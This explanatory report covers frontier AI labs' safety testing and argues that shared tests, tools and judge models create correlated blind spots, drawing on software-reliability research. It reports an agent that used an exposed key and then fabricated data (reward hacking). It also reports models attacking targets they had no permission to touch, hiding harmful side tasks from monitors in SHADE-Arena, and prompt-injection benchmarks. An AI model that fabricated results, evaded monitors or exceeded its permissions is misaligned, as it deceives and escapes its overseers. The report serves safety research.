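# Shared AI safety tests and the flaws that every lab can miss

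## How AI labs test models and pass on fixes

AI safety testing means checking an artificial-intelligence model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, usually before its developer releases it. It mainly concerns general-purpose models, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks for very different users. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable of these models and are known as frontier developers, or labs. They compete, but they have come to use many of the same tests and tell one another about some of the flaws they find. A flaw here is an unwanted behaviour or disposition of a model, or an error in its training, that the developer would correct if it knew about it. When one lab finds a flaw, the others can copy the fix, but sharing tests may make it more likely that every lab misses the same flaw.

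### What the labs test, and who does the testing

Some tests measure abilities, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Testers also try to get past the model's refusals with tricks called jailbreaks. They also watch how it behaves when it works unsupervised, for example whether it lies about what it has done.

Test results can change a lab's release plans. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that, as of the end of November 2026, both companies had recently paused the testing and release of models that fell short of safety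 standards.

Labs use several testing methods together. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks used to compare models. In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make the system misbehave so that the developer learns of its faults before the public does. Auditors formally review a model or the company's procedures, and field tests follow a system in real use.

A lab's evaluation suite is the whole set of tests it runs on a model. Each test starts from a prompt, or from a longer scenario in which the model has files, tools and a job to do. Software runs the model through the scenario, often many times, and records every step. A grader then scores the record. A simple program can grade a sum or a piece of code, but grading conduct takes a person or another AI model, which testers call a judge model. A flaw can go undetected at any of these stages. The scenario may never provoke the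 behaviour, the software may leave out the one tool that the model would have misused, or the grader may score the behaviour as a good answer.

Companies do much of this work themselves, but they also give access to outside evaluators, both private organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Outside red teams often have less access than a lab's own staff, as Bengio and colleagues note, though they can notice things that insiders miss. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators access like that of employees, in response to a similar proposal from Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that companies that had signed an accord with the Trump administration agreed on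 3 December 2026 to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety.

### The life of a flaw

Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed. During training, an AI agent (a model that works through a task with tools) came across an exposed access key and used it to look for historical data. When the retrieval failed, the agent made the data up. OpenAI calls this kind of behaviour reward hacking, which means that a system earns a reward in a way that nobody intended.

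Such a flaw typically enters through the scoring. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If the grader cannot distinguish invented figures from real ones, fabrication scores as well as honest work and takes less effort. The flaw then goes unseen because the model's results look good. Its safety tests may look good too, particularly if they rely on a similar grader. A flaw is latent if it stays unseen for a long time, because the behaviour rarely appears or is hard to recognise.

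To detect a flaw, someone has to come across an instance of it and recognize that it is wrong. An engineer might read the agent's log, or a tester might check its figures against the original records. The developer then has to diagnose the flaw, and a shallow diagnosis leads to a fix that doesn't reach the underlying cause. Removing the exposed key, for example, would close one route to the data but leave the model's tendency to invent data unchanged. A deeper fix would change the grader and retrain the model. The developer could also add a separate monitor to check the model's claims. All of this gets harder after release. Bengio and colleagues point out that repairing a widely used model disrupts the services that depend on it, and that the measures developers can take at that stage have limited effect.

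The developer can only then begin fix-sharing, which means telling other labs about the flaw and giving them the fix. Sometimes the test case that exposed the flaw is the most useful thing to share, because another lab can run it on its own model the same day.

### How fixes travel

Publication reaches the most people. *contributing to technical research in the ai safety end game*, an essay on how outside researchers influence the labs, cites the work of the researcher Owain Evans, which contributed to the discovery of emergent misalignment. This is when a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The discovery led to research on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour in the instructions during training so that the model does not carry it over to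 situations where nobody asked for it. The essay attributes the influence of such work to the fact that it exposed a problem. But publishing a detailed account of a jailbreak also gives people instructions for misuse, and a company may not want to advertise the faults of its own product.

Labs can also share safety information more privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement that lets members exchange confidential information about weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or tamper with them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the Forum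 planned to try similar exchanges with companies outside its membership.

The agreement could in principle cover any flaw that makes a model unsafe, but most of the examples in the update concern outsiders who attack or misuse a model, which rivals have an obvious common interest in preventing. They also have a common interest in detecting competitors who train imitation models on their systems' answers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* describes the three companies using the channel to pool information for this purpose in April 2026. The Forum's published record contains much less evidence of a different kind of disclosure, in which a company tells a rival that its own model fabricates data.

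Members also share tests through this channel. The Frontier Model Forum used the agreement to develop datasets for evaluating how models handle prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and computer security. A May 2026 issue brief from the Forum lists the design of evaluations and red-teaming among the purposes for which members may use the information they receive. A lab that learns of a rival's discovery may well gain a new test as well as a fix, which would make the two labs' evaluation suites a little more alike.

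People who change jobs have a similar effect. Geoffrey Irving, whom TIME profiled in 2024, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the UK government's AI safety institute. A researcher who makes such moves brings a sense of which failures to look for and how to look for them. Nobody seems to have measured how many fixes spread this way.

Direct contact between labs is growing, though much of it is still being planned. Mint reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, with neither side keeping the other's data. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, said only that the two had neared a deal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the same two companies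 and Google are also exploring a self-regulatory body modeled on the one that oversees American brokers. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could help fixes pass between labs faster. If it also set common tests, it would make the labs' methods more alike.

It is hard to say how fast fixes move through these channels. The Forum's progress update lists the kinds of material members exchanged, but not how many fixes they shared or how quickly. Bengio and colleagues find that the lack of incident reporting makes it difficult to judge how well any of the industry's risk-management practices work. They also describe information sharing as fragmented between developers and the companies that deploy their models. Publishing a fix or warning does not guarantee a quick repair,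 either. In May 2026, a jailbreak that had circulated openly since an earlier model from the Chinese company DeepSeek still worked unaltered on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Sharing fixes quickly shortens only the last part of the time a flaw persists. Suppose a flaw goes unnoticed for twelve months, the lab that finds it takes two months to diagnose and repair it, and the other labs take one more month to adopt the repair. The other labs' models then have the flaw for fifteen months. Adopting the repair in a day instead of a month would cut that by about one month, while halving the time to discovery would cut it by six.

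### The case for similarity, and an objection

Whether one fix can work for every lab depends on how similar their models are, and they are very similar. The leading labs all train transformers, a type of neural network, on much the same text from the internet. They first train the models to predict the next piece of text, and they sell the result to the public as an assistant. Some writers on AI risk consider this similarity lucky. Suppose that each distinct way of building AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If four labs all use the same method, the total risk is 10%, but if they use four unrelated methods, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Safety researchers also have only one kind of system to understand, and what they learn from one lab's model probably applies to the rest.

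Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have debated whether this similarity will last. Those who expect it to last argue that training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use somebody else's, and the few that train their own will copy a training method that has already worked. Some of them conclude that if the first very capable system has a hidden defect, its successors and competitors will probably have it too, so everything depends on getting that system right.

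The pessimists' critics answer that this argument leaves out correction. They say that early, clumsy systems will misbehave and get caught, or a researcher will demonstrate the fault convincingly, and either event will warn everyone who builds in the same way. They see no reason why similarity between models should make such warnings rarer, though they concede that if all models have the same defect, no sound model can expose it. The pessimists add that organisations often keep copying a method after someone has shown that it is unsafe.

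Another dispute is over what different labs' models have in common. Two labs can use the same algorithm but different final training, so a flaw that comes from the final training may affect only one lab's models. That would limit both the damage and the usefulness of a shared fix. But Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may therefore share vulnerabilities.

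Even if the optimists are right that models are similar, sharing fixes may not protect against the flaws that matter most.

1. The leading labs build their models in similar ways, so a flaw in one lab's model is often present in the others.
2. For the same reason, a remedy that works at one lab will often work at the rest.
3. Labs that build alike also tend to test alike, because they worry about the same failures, hire from the same pool of people and draw on common tools.
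4. When labs test alike, a flaw that gets past one lab's tests is more likely to get past the others' tests too.
5. Nobody can share a fix for a flaw until someone has found the flaw.
6. Fix-sharing therefore gives the least protection against flaws in a correlated blind spot, that is, flaws that several labs' tests all tend to miss for the same reason.

The optimists themselves accept premises 1 and 2. Premise 5 is nearly a truism, although a lab can remove a flaw by accident when it changes its training for another reason. It then can't tell the others about the fix, because it doesn't know what it fixed. The argument therefore depends on premises 3 and 4, which are both matters of degree. The Forum's datasets and the movement of staff give some support to premise 3, but two labs with similar models need not examine them in the same way.

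Premise 5 also doesn't require the finder to be a lab. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. If a new version flatters its users absurdly or refuses harmless requests, some of them will complain within days, so it matters little that every lab's tests missed the problem.

Latent flaws are harder to catch. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in a suite of 10,000 test conversations. If the public holds 100 million conversations a day, the behaviour occurs about a hundred times daily, but each instance reaches a different person, who sees one odd answer and has no reason to suspect a pattern. If the answer is an invented figure that looks right, that person doesn't notice anything wrong. Mass use therefore helps reveal rare behaviours only when people can recognise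 them, and a rare fault that produces plausible answers can remain in every lab's models until someone looks for it with a different method.

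## Why sharing fixes helps only when labs detect flaws independently

How long a flaw goes unnoticed depends on how many labs are looking for it and whether they look in different ways. If they all look in the same way, five labs may take almost as long as one to find it, and a fast way to share fixes helps little because there are few fixes to share. The two calculations below give the time until the first lab finds a flaw and the chance that every lab misses it. Their numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of how real labs perform.

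### The wait for the first discovery

Suppose that five labs' models have the same flaw and that each lab, working alone, would find it after 30 months on average. Each lab then has about a 1 in 30 chance of finding it in any given month. Suppose also that detection is independent, so one lab's failure to find the flaw does not make another lab's failure more likely. The chance that at least one lab finds it in a given month is then about 5 in 30, and the first discovery comes after about 6 months on average. If sharing the fix takes another half-month, the other labs have it after about 6.5 months instead of 30.

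Now suppose that part of each lab's detection comes from a common source, such as an outside evaluator that all five hire or a benchmark that all five run. All five labs learn of the flaw from this source at the same moment, or none does. Let b be the fraction of detection that comes from it. Each lab's own work then finds the flaw at a rate of (1 − b)/30 per month, and the common source finds it at a rate of b/30. Five private searches and one common search together give a rate of

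(5(1 − b) + b) / 30 per month.

A lab with no contact with the others would still need 30 months, whatever the value of b. b changes only the number of separate searches, which is 5 − 4b, or five when b is 0, three when b is 0.5 and 1.4 when b is 0.9.

| Fraction of detection from the common source (b) | Average wait for the first discovery | Time that sharing saves each lab | Chance that no lab has found the flaw after two years |
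|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | about 23.5 months | 2% |
| 0.5 | 10 months | about 19.5 months | 9% |
| 0.9 | 21.4 months | about 8 months | 33% |
| 1 | 30 months | 0 months | 45% |

Moderate overlap does little damage. Raising b from 0 to 0.5 delays the first discovery by four months, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 delays it by more than eleven. When b is 1, all five labs learn of the flaw at the same time, so they have nothing to tell each other. Lowering b from 0.9 to 0.8 would bring the first discovery forward by almost five months, whereas sharing fixes instantly would save half a month at most.

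This calculation keeps each lab's own search time at 30 months, but pooling could shorten it, because labs that work together may build a better evaluation suite than any of them could build alone. However, if pooling raises b from 0.5 to 0.9, it must also cut each lab's search time from 30 months to 14 just to keep the time to first discovery at 10 months. A good common suite might help a lab with poor tests that much, but probably not a lab with good ones.

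### Why separate tests miss the same flaws

Even labs that share no tests, staff or results will tend to miss the same flaws, because some flaws are harder to find than others. The miss probability, q, is the chance that a given test procedure fails to find a given flaw that is present. If n labs each run the procedure separately, the chance that they all miss that flaw is qⁿ. The share of all flaws that every lab misses is the average of qⁿ over the flaws. Averaging q first and then raising the result to the nth power gives too low an answer.

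Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved this for two runs of one procedure. The runs miss more flaws than the shortcut predicts unless q is the same for every flaw, and the researchers were certain that this is never true of a real procedure. The gap equals the variance of q, a measure of how much q differs from flaw to flaw. The same inequality holds for more than two runs. The proof covers repeated tests of a single program, but five labs whose models have the same flaw are in a similar situation if the flaw is about equally hard to find in each model.

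In a set of 1,000 flaws, 900 might be easy to find (q = 0.1) and 100 hard (q = 0.9). One lab would then miss 90 of the easy flaws and 90 of the hard ones, or 18% of the total. Five separate runs of similar tests would catch almost all the easy flaws but miss 59 of the hard ones (100 × 0.9⁵), so 5.9% of the flaws would escape all five labs. That is about 300 times the share that the shortcut gives, which is 0.18⁵, or about 0.02%. If the labs instead relied on one common result, such as a single evaluator's report, they would all miss the 18% of flaws that the evaluator missed.

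The shortcut fails because a miss is evidence that the flaw is hard. A flaw picked at random has a 10% chance of being hard, but half of the flaws that one lab misses are hard. One miss therefore raises the second lab's chance of missing the flaw from 18% to 50%. After two misses, the third lab's chance of missing it is 82%.

In this example, the labs' results are conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent for any particular flaw. They are not unconditionally independent, because the results are correlated when a flaw is picked at random and nobody knows its difficulty. Labs need unconditional independence, since no lab knows the difficulty of a flaw it hasn't found. Two labs can therefore keep their testing teams completely apart and still tend to miss the same flaws.

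### Programs that people and AI agents wrote separately

This reasoning comes from research on redundant software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's answer. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that the versions tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of flight control software, where landing in turbulent wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in calm weather. If one version fails on some input, the input was probably a hard one, so a second version is more likely to fail on it too.

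In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work and ran every program on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed and the rest succeeded more than 99% of the time, yet on some inputs eight of them failed together. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), 1,255 of the inputs made at least two programs fail, compared with the 127 that independence would predict. On a questionnaire, the students named very similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

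In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program from the original specification. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. Over a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent.

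Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents, across different tools and programming languages, computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent tools in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

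Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They also found that 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. But the groups that did fail gave wrong answers on about 416 inputs each, no better than a typical faulty program. Voting corrects a mistake that only one program makes, but if two of the three make the same mistake, the group gives the wrong answer.

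Both experiments examined how people and agents make faults, without measuring how well anyone finds them. They support the idea that separately built systems often share flaws, but do not show whether testers overlook the same flaws, which depends on how the testers search.

### What a different method adds

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that work by different methods, so that one team may find easy what another finds hard. Littlewood and colleagues later carried the idea over to testing. For two methods, A and B, the share of flaws that both miss is

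(mean q of A) × (mean q of B) + covariance of the two.

The covariance is positive if flaws that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, so the pair misses more flaws than independence would predict. It is negative, and the pair misses fewer, if A's hard flaws tend to be easy for B. When B is a second run of A, the covariance is the variance of q, which is never negative.

In the example of the thousand flaws, five labs with similar tests left 59 undiscovered. Adding five more such labs would reduce that to 35. A single additional lab with a different method, which misses half of the easy flaws but only 30% of the hard ones, would reduce it from 59 to 18. It would take twelve more labs with the familiar method to do as well, even though the different method alone misses 48% of all flaws and the familiar one misses 18%. A lab that ranked its tests by how many flaws each one finds might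 therefore drop the test that finds the most flaws the others miss.

The example also favors repetition by assuming that each new run has a one-in-ten chance of finding a hard flaw. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how often several models trained on the same dataset will all make an error on the same case. If the errors come from chance events during training, new runs on the same data will differ, and some will get the case right. But if the dataset happens to contain nothing relevant to the case, new runs do not help much, and more data is needed.

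Test suites have a similar limit. Rerunning a suite can reveal a behaviour that its scenarios provoke only occasionally. But if none of the scenarios can provoke the behaviour, q is 1, and the suite won't reveal the flaw no matter how many labs run it.

Littlewood and colleagues analysed data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling. The experimenters trained some computer science students to look for faults by reading code and others to look for them by running tests. The analysis covers 27 code checkers and 36 testers, who examined two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults of kinds that had turned up at real signalling contractors. The two groups had trouble with different faults. In Program 2, one fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, while another was missed by 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers.

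From these rates one can calculate what share of the faults would remain, on average, after two people had examined a program.

| | Two checkers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, if the methods were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs. In Program 2 the covariance was negative, so the pair missed fewer faults than independence would predict. In Program 1 it was slightly positive, but mixing the methods still beat repeating either one. The results for pairs were calculated from how often individual students missed each of sixteen faults, so the exact percentages mean little outside the experiment.

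A negative covariance also doesn't guarantee that mixing is best. Littlewood and colleagues calculated results for a hypothetical program with a larger share of the faults that testers find easily. Two testers would miss 19.2% of its faults and a mixed pair would miss 19.4%, because testing was much more effective than the other method for this program. But if two runs of one method would be as effective as two runs of the other, one run of each is always better, as long as the methods differ at all.

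### Tests and fixes that make models more alike

Developers repair the flaws they find with common tests, so these tests also change the models. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) modelled two programs that separate teams write and then debug. If each team uses its own randomly generated test suite, the programs still fail independently on any given input. If both teams use the same suite, debugging tends to remove the same faults from both programs and leave the same faults in, so the programs become more likely to fail together. Knight and Leveson guarded against this in their experiment by giving each student's program a different set of 200 entry tests.

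Sharing test suites can still make sense. Popov and Littlewood point out that if tests are expensive to write and cheap to run, both teams can run both suites. Each program then gets twice as much testing, and the pair ends up at least as reliable as it would with separate suites. AI safety tests often fit that description, since a lab can copy a rival's scenarios for much less than it costs to invent them. But the advantage depends on having two suites to pool, and labs that stop writing their own tests after pooling are left with one suite.

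Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, reached a milder conclusion about common tests by looking at the share of remaining faults that two programs have in common. If both teams remove faults in the same order, that share stays about the same on average while the total number of faults falls. If at least one team removes faults in random order, the share falls too. Suppose 10% of the faults are common at the start and testing removes three-quarters of all faults. The common share stays at about 10% in the first case and drops to about 2.5% in the second.

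Bishop's result depends on the assumption that widespread faults are no harder to find than rare ones. If tests catch the rare faults first, widespread faults can become a larger share of those that remain. Bishop found some support for the assumption in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, but called for more studies. The assumption may not hold for AI labs, because a flaw in every lab's models may be one that their usual tests have already missed.

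Shared fixes can have the same effect as shared tests. Popov and Littlewood note that a clarification sent to all teams works like a common test, and that an incorrect instruction would give every team the same fault. Sharing fixes between AI labs has the same weakness. If a remedy only stops a flaw from showing up in tests, labs that copy it will hide the flaw in their own models, making it harder for the next tester to detect.

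### The same question about alignment techniques

Developers also depend on uncorrelated failures when they try to make models safe. Many favour defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this approach depends on correlation. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques would add nothing.

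Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as sudden jumps in ability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Three techniques that fit easily into current training have nearly the same weaknesses. In the first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. In the second, an AI model rates the answers according to written principles. In the third, weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions, and the second and third also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems.

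Some other techniques have different weaknesses but would cost developers more. One is the proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prioritize such techniques over ones that fail less often but fail in the same circumstances as the rest. In the example, the lab with the unfamiliar test method was valuable for the same reason.

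They call their comparison exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measurements. It leaves out safety evaluations, so it isn't evidence that the labs' tests share blind spots. But it is relevant to which flaws the tests will have to catch. If the labs' training techniques fail under the same conditions, the resulting flaws will appear in several labs' models at about the same time, and the labs will depend on someone's tests to find them.

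### What the calculations leave out

The 5.9% figure assumes that the labs' results are independent for any given flaw. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, examined what happens when teams' results are not independent because they share something, such as an ambiguous specification or a set of test cases. A judge model that several AI labs use to score behaviour could have the same effect. If it scores a fabricated figure as real, it may do so for all of them. The share of flaws that all five labs miss would then lie between 5.9% and 18%, the share if all five always got the same result.

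Salako and Strigini also argue that keeping teams completely isolated is not always best. Contact between teams can improve each team's program so much that the programs together become more reliable, even though their failures are more closely correlated. Labs that discuss which failures worry them may likewise all become better at finding flaws, while becoming somewhat less independent.

Counting flaws also treats them all as equally serious. Littlewood and colleagues instead weight each software fault by how often it makes the program fail, and the same inequalities hold. Failure frequency is a reasonable measure of harm for a railway program, but a worse one for an AI model, because helping somebody build a weapon once is more harmful than giving a thousand slightly flattering answers.

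In both calculations, a lab that detects a flaw recognises it and tells the others. In practice, testers may see the behaviour and mistake it for a harmless oddity, or a lab may recognise the flaw and keep quiet, in which case independent detection doesn't help the other labs. The calculations also leave out false alarms. An unfamiliar method that reports many nonexistent flaws takes up staff time, and a lab may stop using it before it finds anything important.

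The values of b and q for AI labs are unknown and would be hard to measure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software in *Modelling software design diversity*. They found that engineers cannot assume that versions fail independently, and that it is hard to assess how dependent the failures are. The overlap between the flaws that different testers find gives a rough estimate of how many remain, but the estimate will be too low if the testers tend to miss the same ones.

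## Which tests, tools and testers the labs have in common

The labs' published documents show what kinds of things they share, but not how much of their flaw-finding comes from shared sources. The labs that describe their testing look for much the same threats, and a few outside organisations examine several labs' models. Anthropic and OpenAI also use some of the same public tests and testing software, but each writes many of its own prompts and scenarios and relies mainly on its own models for judging.

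### Public tests

A lab describes a new model and its test results in a document called a system card. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) within three days of each other in September 2026. Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards as Fable 5.1. Both cards include at least three of the same public tests, and almost certainly a fourth.

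ExploitGym is an academic benchmark in which a model attacks vulnerable software to capture a hidden "flag". In SHADE-Arena, a model does an ordinary task while trying to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. HealthBench measures the quality and safety of health advice. The labs probably also share a fourth benchmark, which tests indirect prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a web page or file are meant to take control of an AI agent. OpenAI used 1,810 such attacks from the testing company Gray Swan, and Anthropic reports results on an external benchmark of the same name.

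Two labs can use the same benchmark to look for different flaws, so a list of shared test names overstates how much their testing overlaps. Anthropic used ExploitGym to measure how well Mythos 5.1 could attack software. OpenAI took some of its hardest problems and planted a second flag outside the assigned target, to see whether a model that kept failing would attack something it had no permission to touch. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. Anthropic used SHADE-Arena to measure how well its model could hide a side task, while OpenAI used it to measure how well a monitor could spot one.

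| Test or tester | Anthropic models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
| SHADE-Arena | Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Indirect prompt injection benchmark | Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| HealthBench | Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Petri (auditing software) | every model since Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra, through the UK institute |
| UK AI Security Institute | Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5, Mythos 5.2 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
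| Apollo Research | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra |
| METR | Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 | GPT-5 |
| CAISI, the US government's testing centre | | GPT-5 |

The table gives examples on the public record, so a missing name does not mean that no test took place.

### How Petri works

Petri is a program that uses AI models to test another model for misbehaviour. Anthropic released it in October 2025 for anyone to use and modify. As Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes, a researcher starts by writing seed instructions that explain in ordinary English what situation to create. In one example, a partner in a wealth management firm asks the tested model for investment recommendations. The client files include a notice that the firm will update the system the next day to favour high-risk investments, which earn the firm more in fees. The researcher wants to know whether the model will act to preserve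 its current goals.

Petri gives each set of seed instructions to a separate auditor model, which creates the test situation. The auditor plays the tested model's conversation partner, writes the files, and invents the tools the tested model can use and the results they return. If the tested model refuses a request, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a different approach.

A judge model then reads the transcript. It first picks out the important passages, which makes it less likely to invent details. It then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user and self-preservation. The researcher reads the conversations with the most worrying scores and often rewrites the seed instructions for another round.

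Anthropic supplied 111 sets of seed instructions and 36 scoring dimensions with Petri as examples, and encouraged users to write their own. Two labs that use Petri run nearly the same tests if they keep these defaults, but share little more than the software if they write their own. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so the variety in the tests depended largely on the people who wrote the seeds.

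The software can also hide behaviour. When Anthropic ran two openly available models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, through an outside service, the models often got the format for using tools wrong. This kept them from acting effectively in the scenarios and made it harder to tell how they would behave with working tools.

### Petri's spread beyond Anthropic

The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the public release. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since then, and AISI has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. AISI also used an internal version on GPT-6 Astra, so a tool that Anthropic developed now helps test its main rival's models.

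Petri runs on Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, which can connect to most companies' models. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose tools also include Inspect. Anthropic wanted Petri to be independent of any lab so that people would trust its results. Independence removes a conflict of interest, but it does not make the tests more varied. If it persuades more labs to adopt Petri, more of them will use the same software and perhaps the same default scenarios. Petri's third version makes this easier to avoid, because users can adjust the auditor and the tested model separately.

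AISI's work on Astra shows that testers can get new results from a common tool. OpenAI's test with the planted flag had found no attacks. AISI wrote a scenario in which the model faces a difficult cybersecurity challenge, earlier attempts have failed and someone seems to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the challenge and took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

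AI models simulated all the targets in AISI's test. Astra often considered that the targets might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. Still, the two tests concern the same kind of flaw and gave very different results, probably because different people designed the situations, so sharing Petri may matter less than sharing seed instructions.

### Judges from the same family

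Anthropic also examined how much Petri's results depend on which models act as auditor and judge. It tested 14 models using all 25 auditor-judge combinations of five models from three companies. The two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its ratings of the rest were closer to theirs. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, gave low scores to worrying conversations in general. Anthropic calls the evidence of favouritism slight. It had tuned the judging instructions for one of its own models, Claude Opus 4.1.

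The labs mostly use their own models for in-house monitoring. Anthropic's main system for reviewing records of its models' work relied on Claude Opus 4.8 in September 2026. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check Astra's reasoning for signs that it was adapting its behaviour to the graders, and GPT-5.6 Sol for other monitoring tests. A quirk in one company's judge model therefore need not affect the other's results. But if judges are generally lenient towards models from their own family, both labs may overlook similar misbehaviour in their own models, even though they use different judges.

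### The outside evaluators

AISI measures rival companies' models on the same scale. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. If AISI's tests leave out a type of attack, it will be missing from both companies' results.

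AISI's tests and its access to models both change over time. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a series of increasingly hard evaluations that AISI began in 2023. Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1, while giving access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Two months later, AISI, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

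METR, a research organisation that studies what AI agents can do and how they might cause harm, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with AISI and advises the European AI Office. For Mythos 5.1, METR assessed how far the model could automate AI research. Its main evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also drew on its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 for trends and earlier models' abilities. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own.

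An evaluator who starts from a lab's scores may inherit the gaps in that lab's tests. METR's own tests did add something, showing that the model was weaker than experts at open-ended research and conceptual argument. But outside testers do not always examine the model that the public gets. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the later model's system card, notes that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

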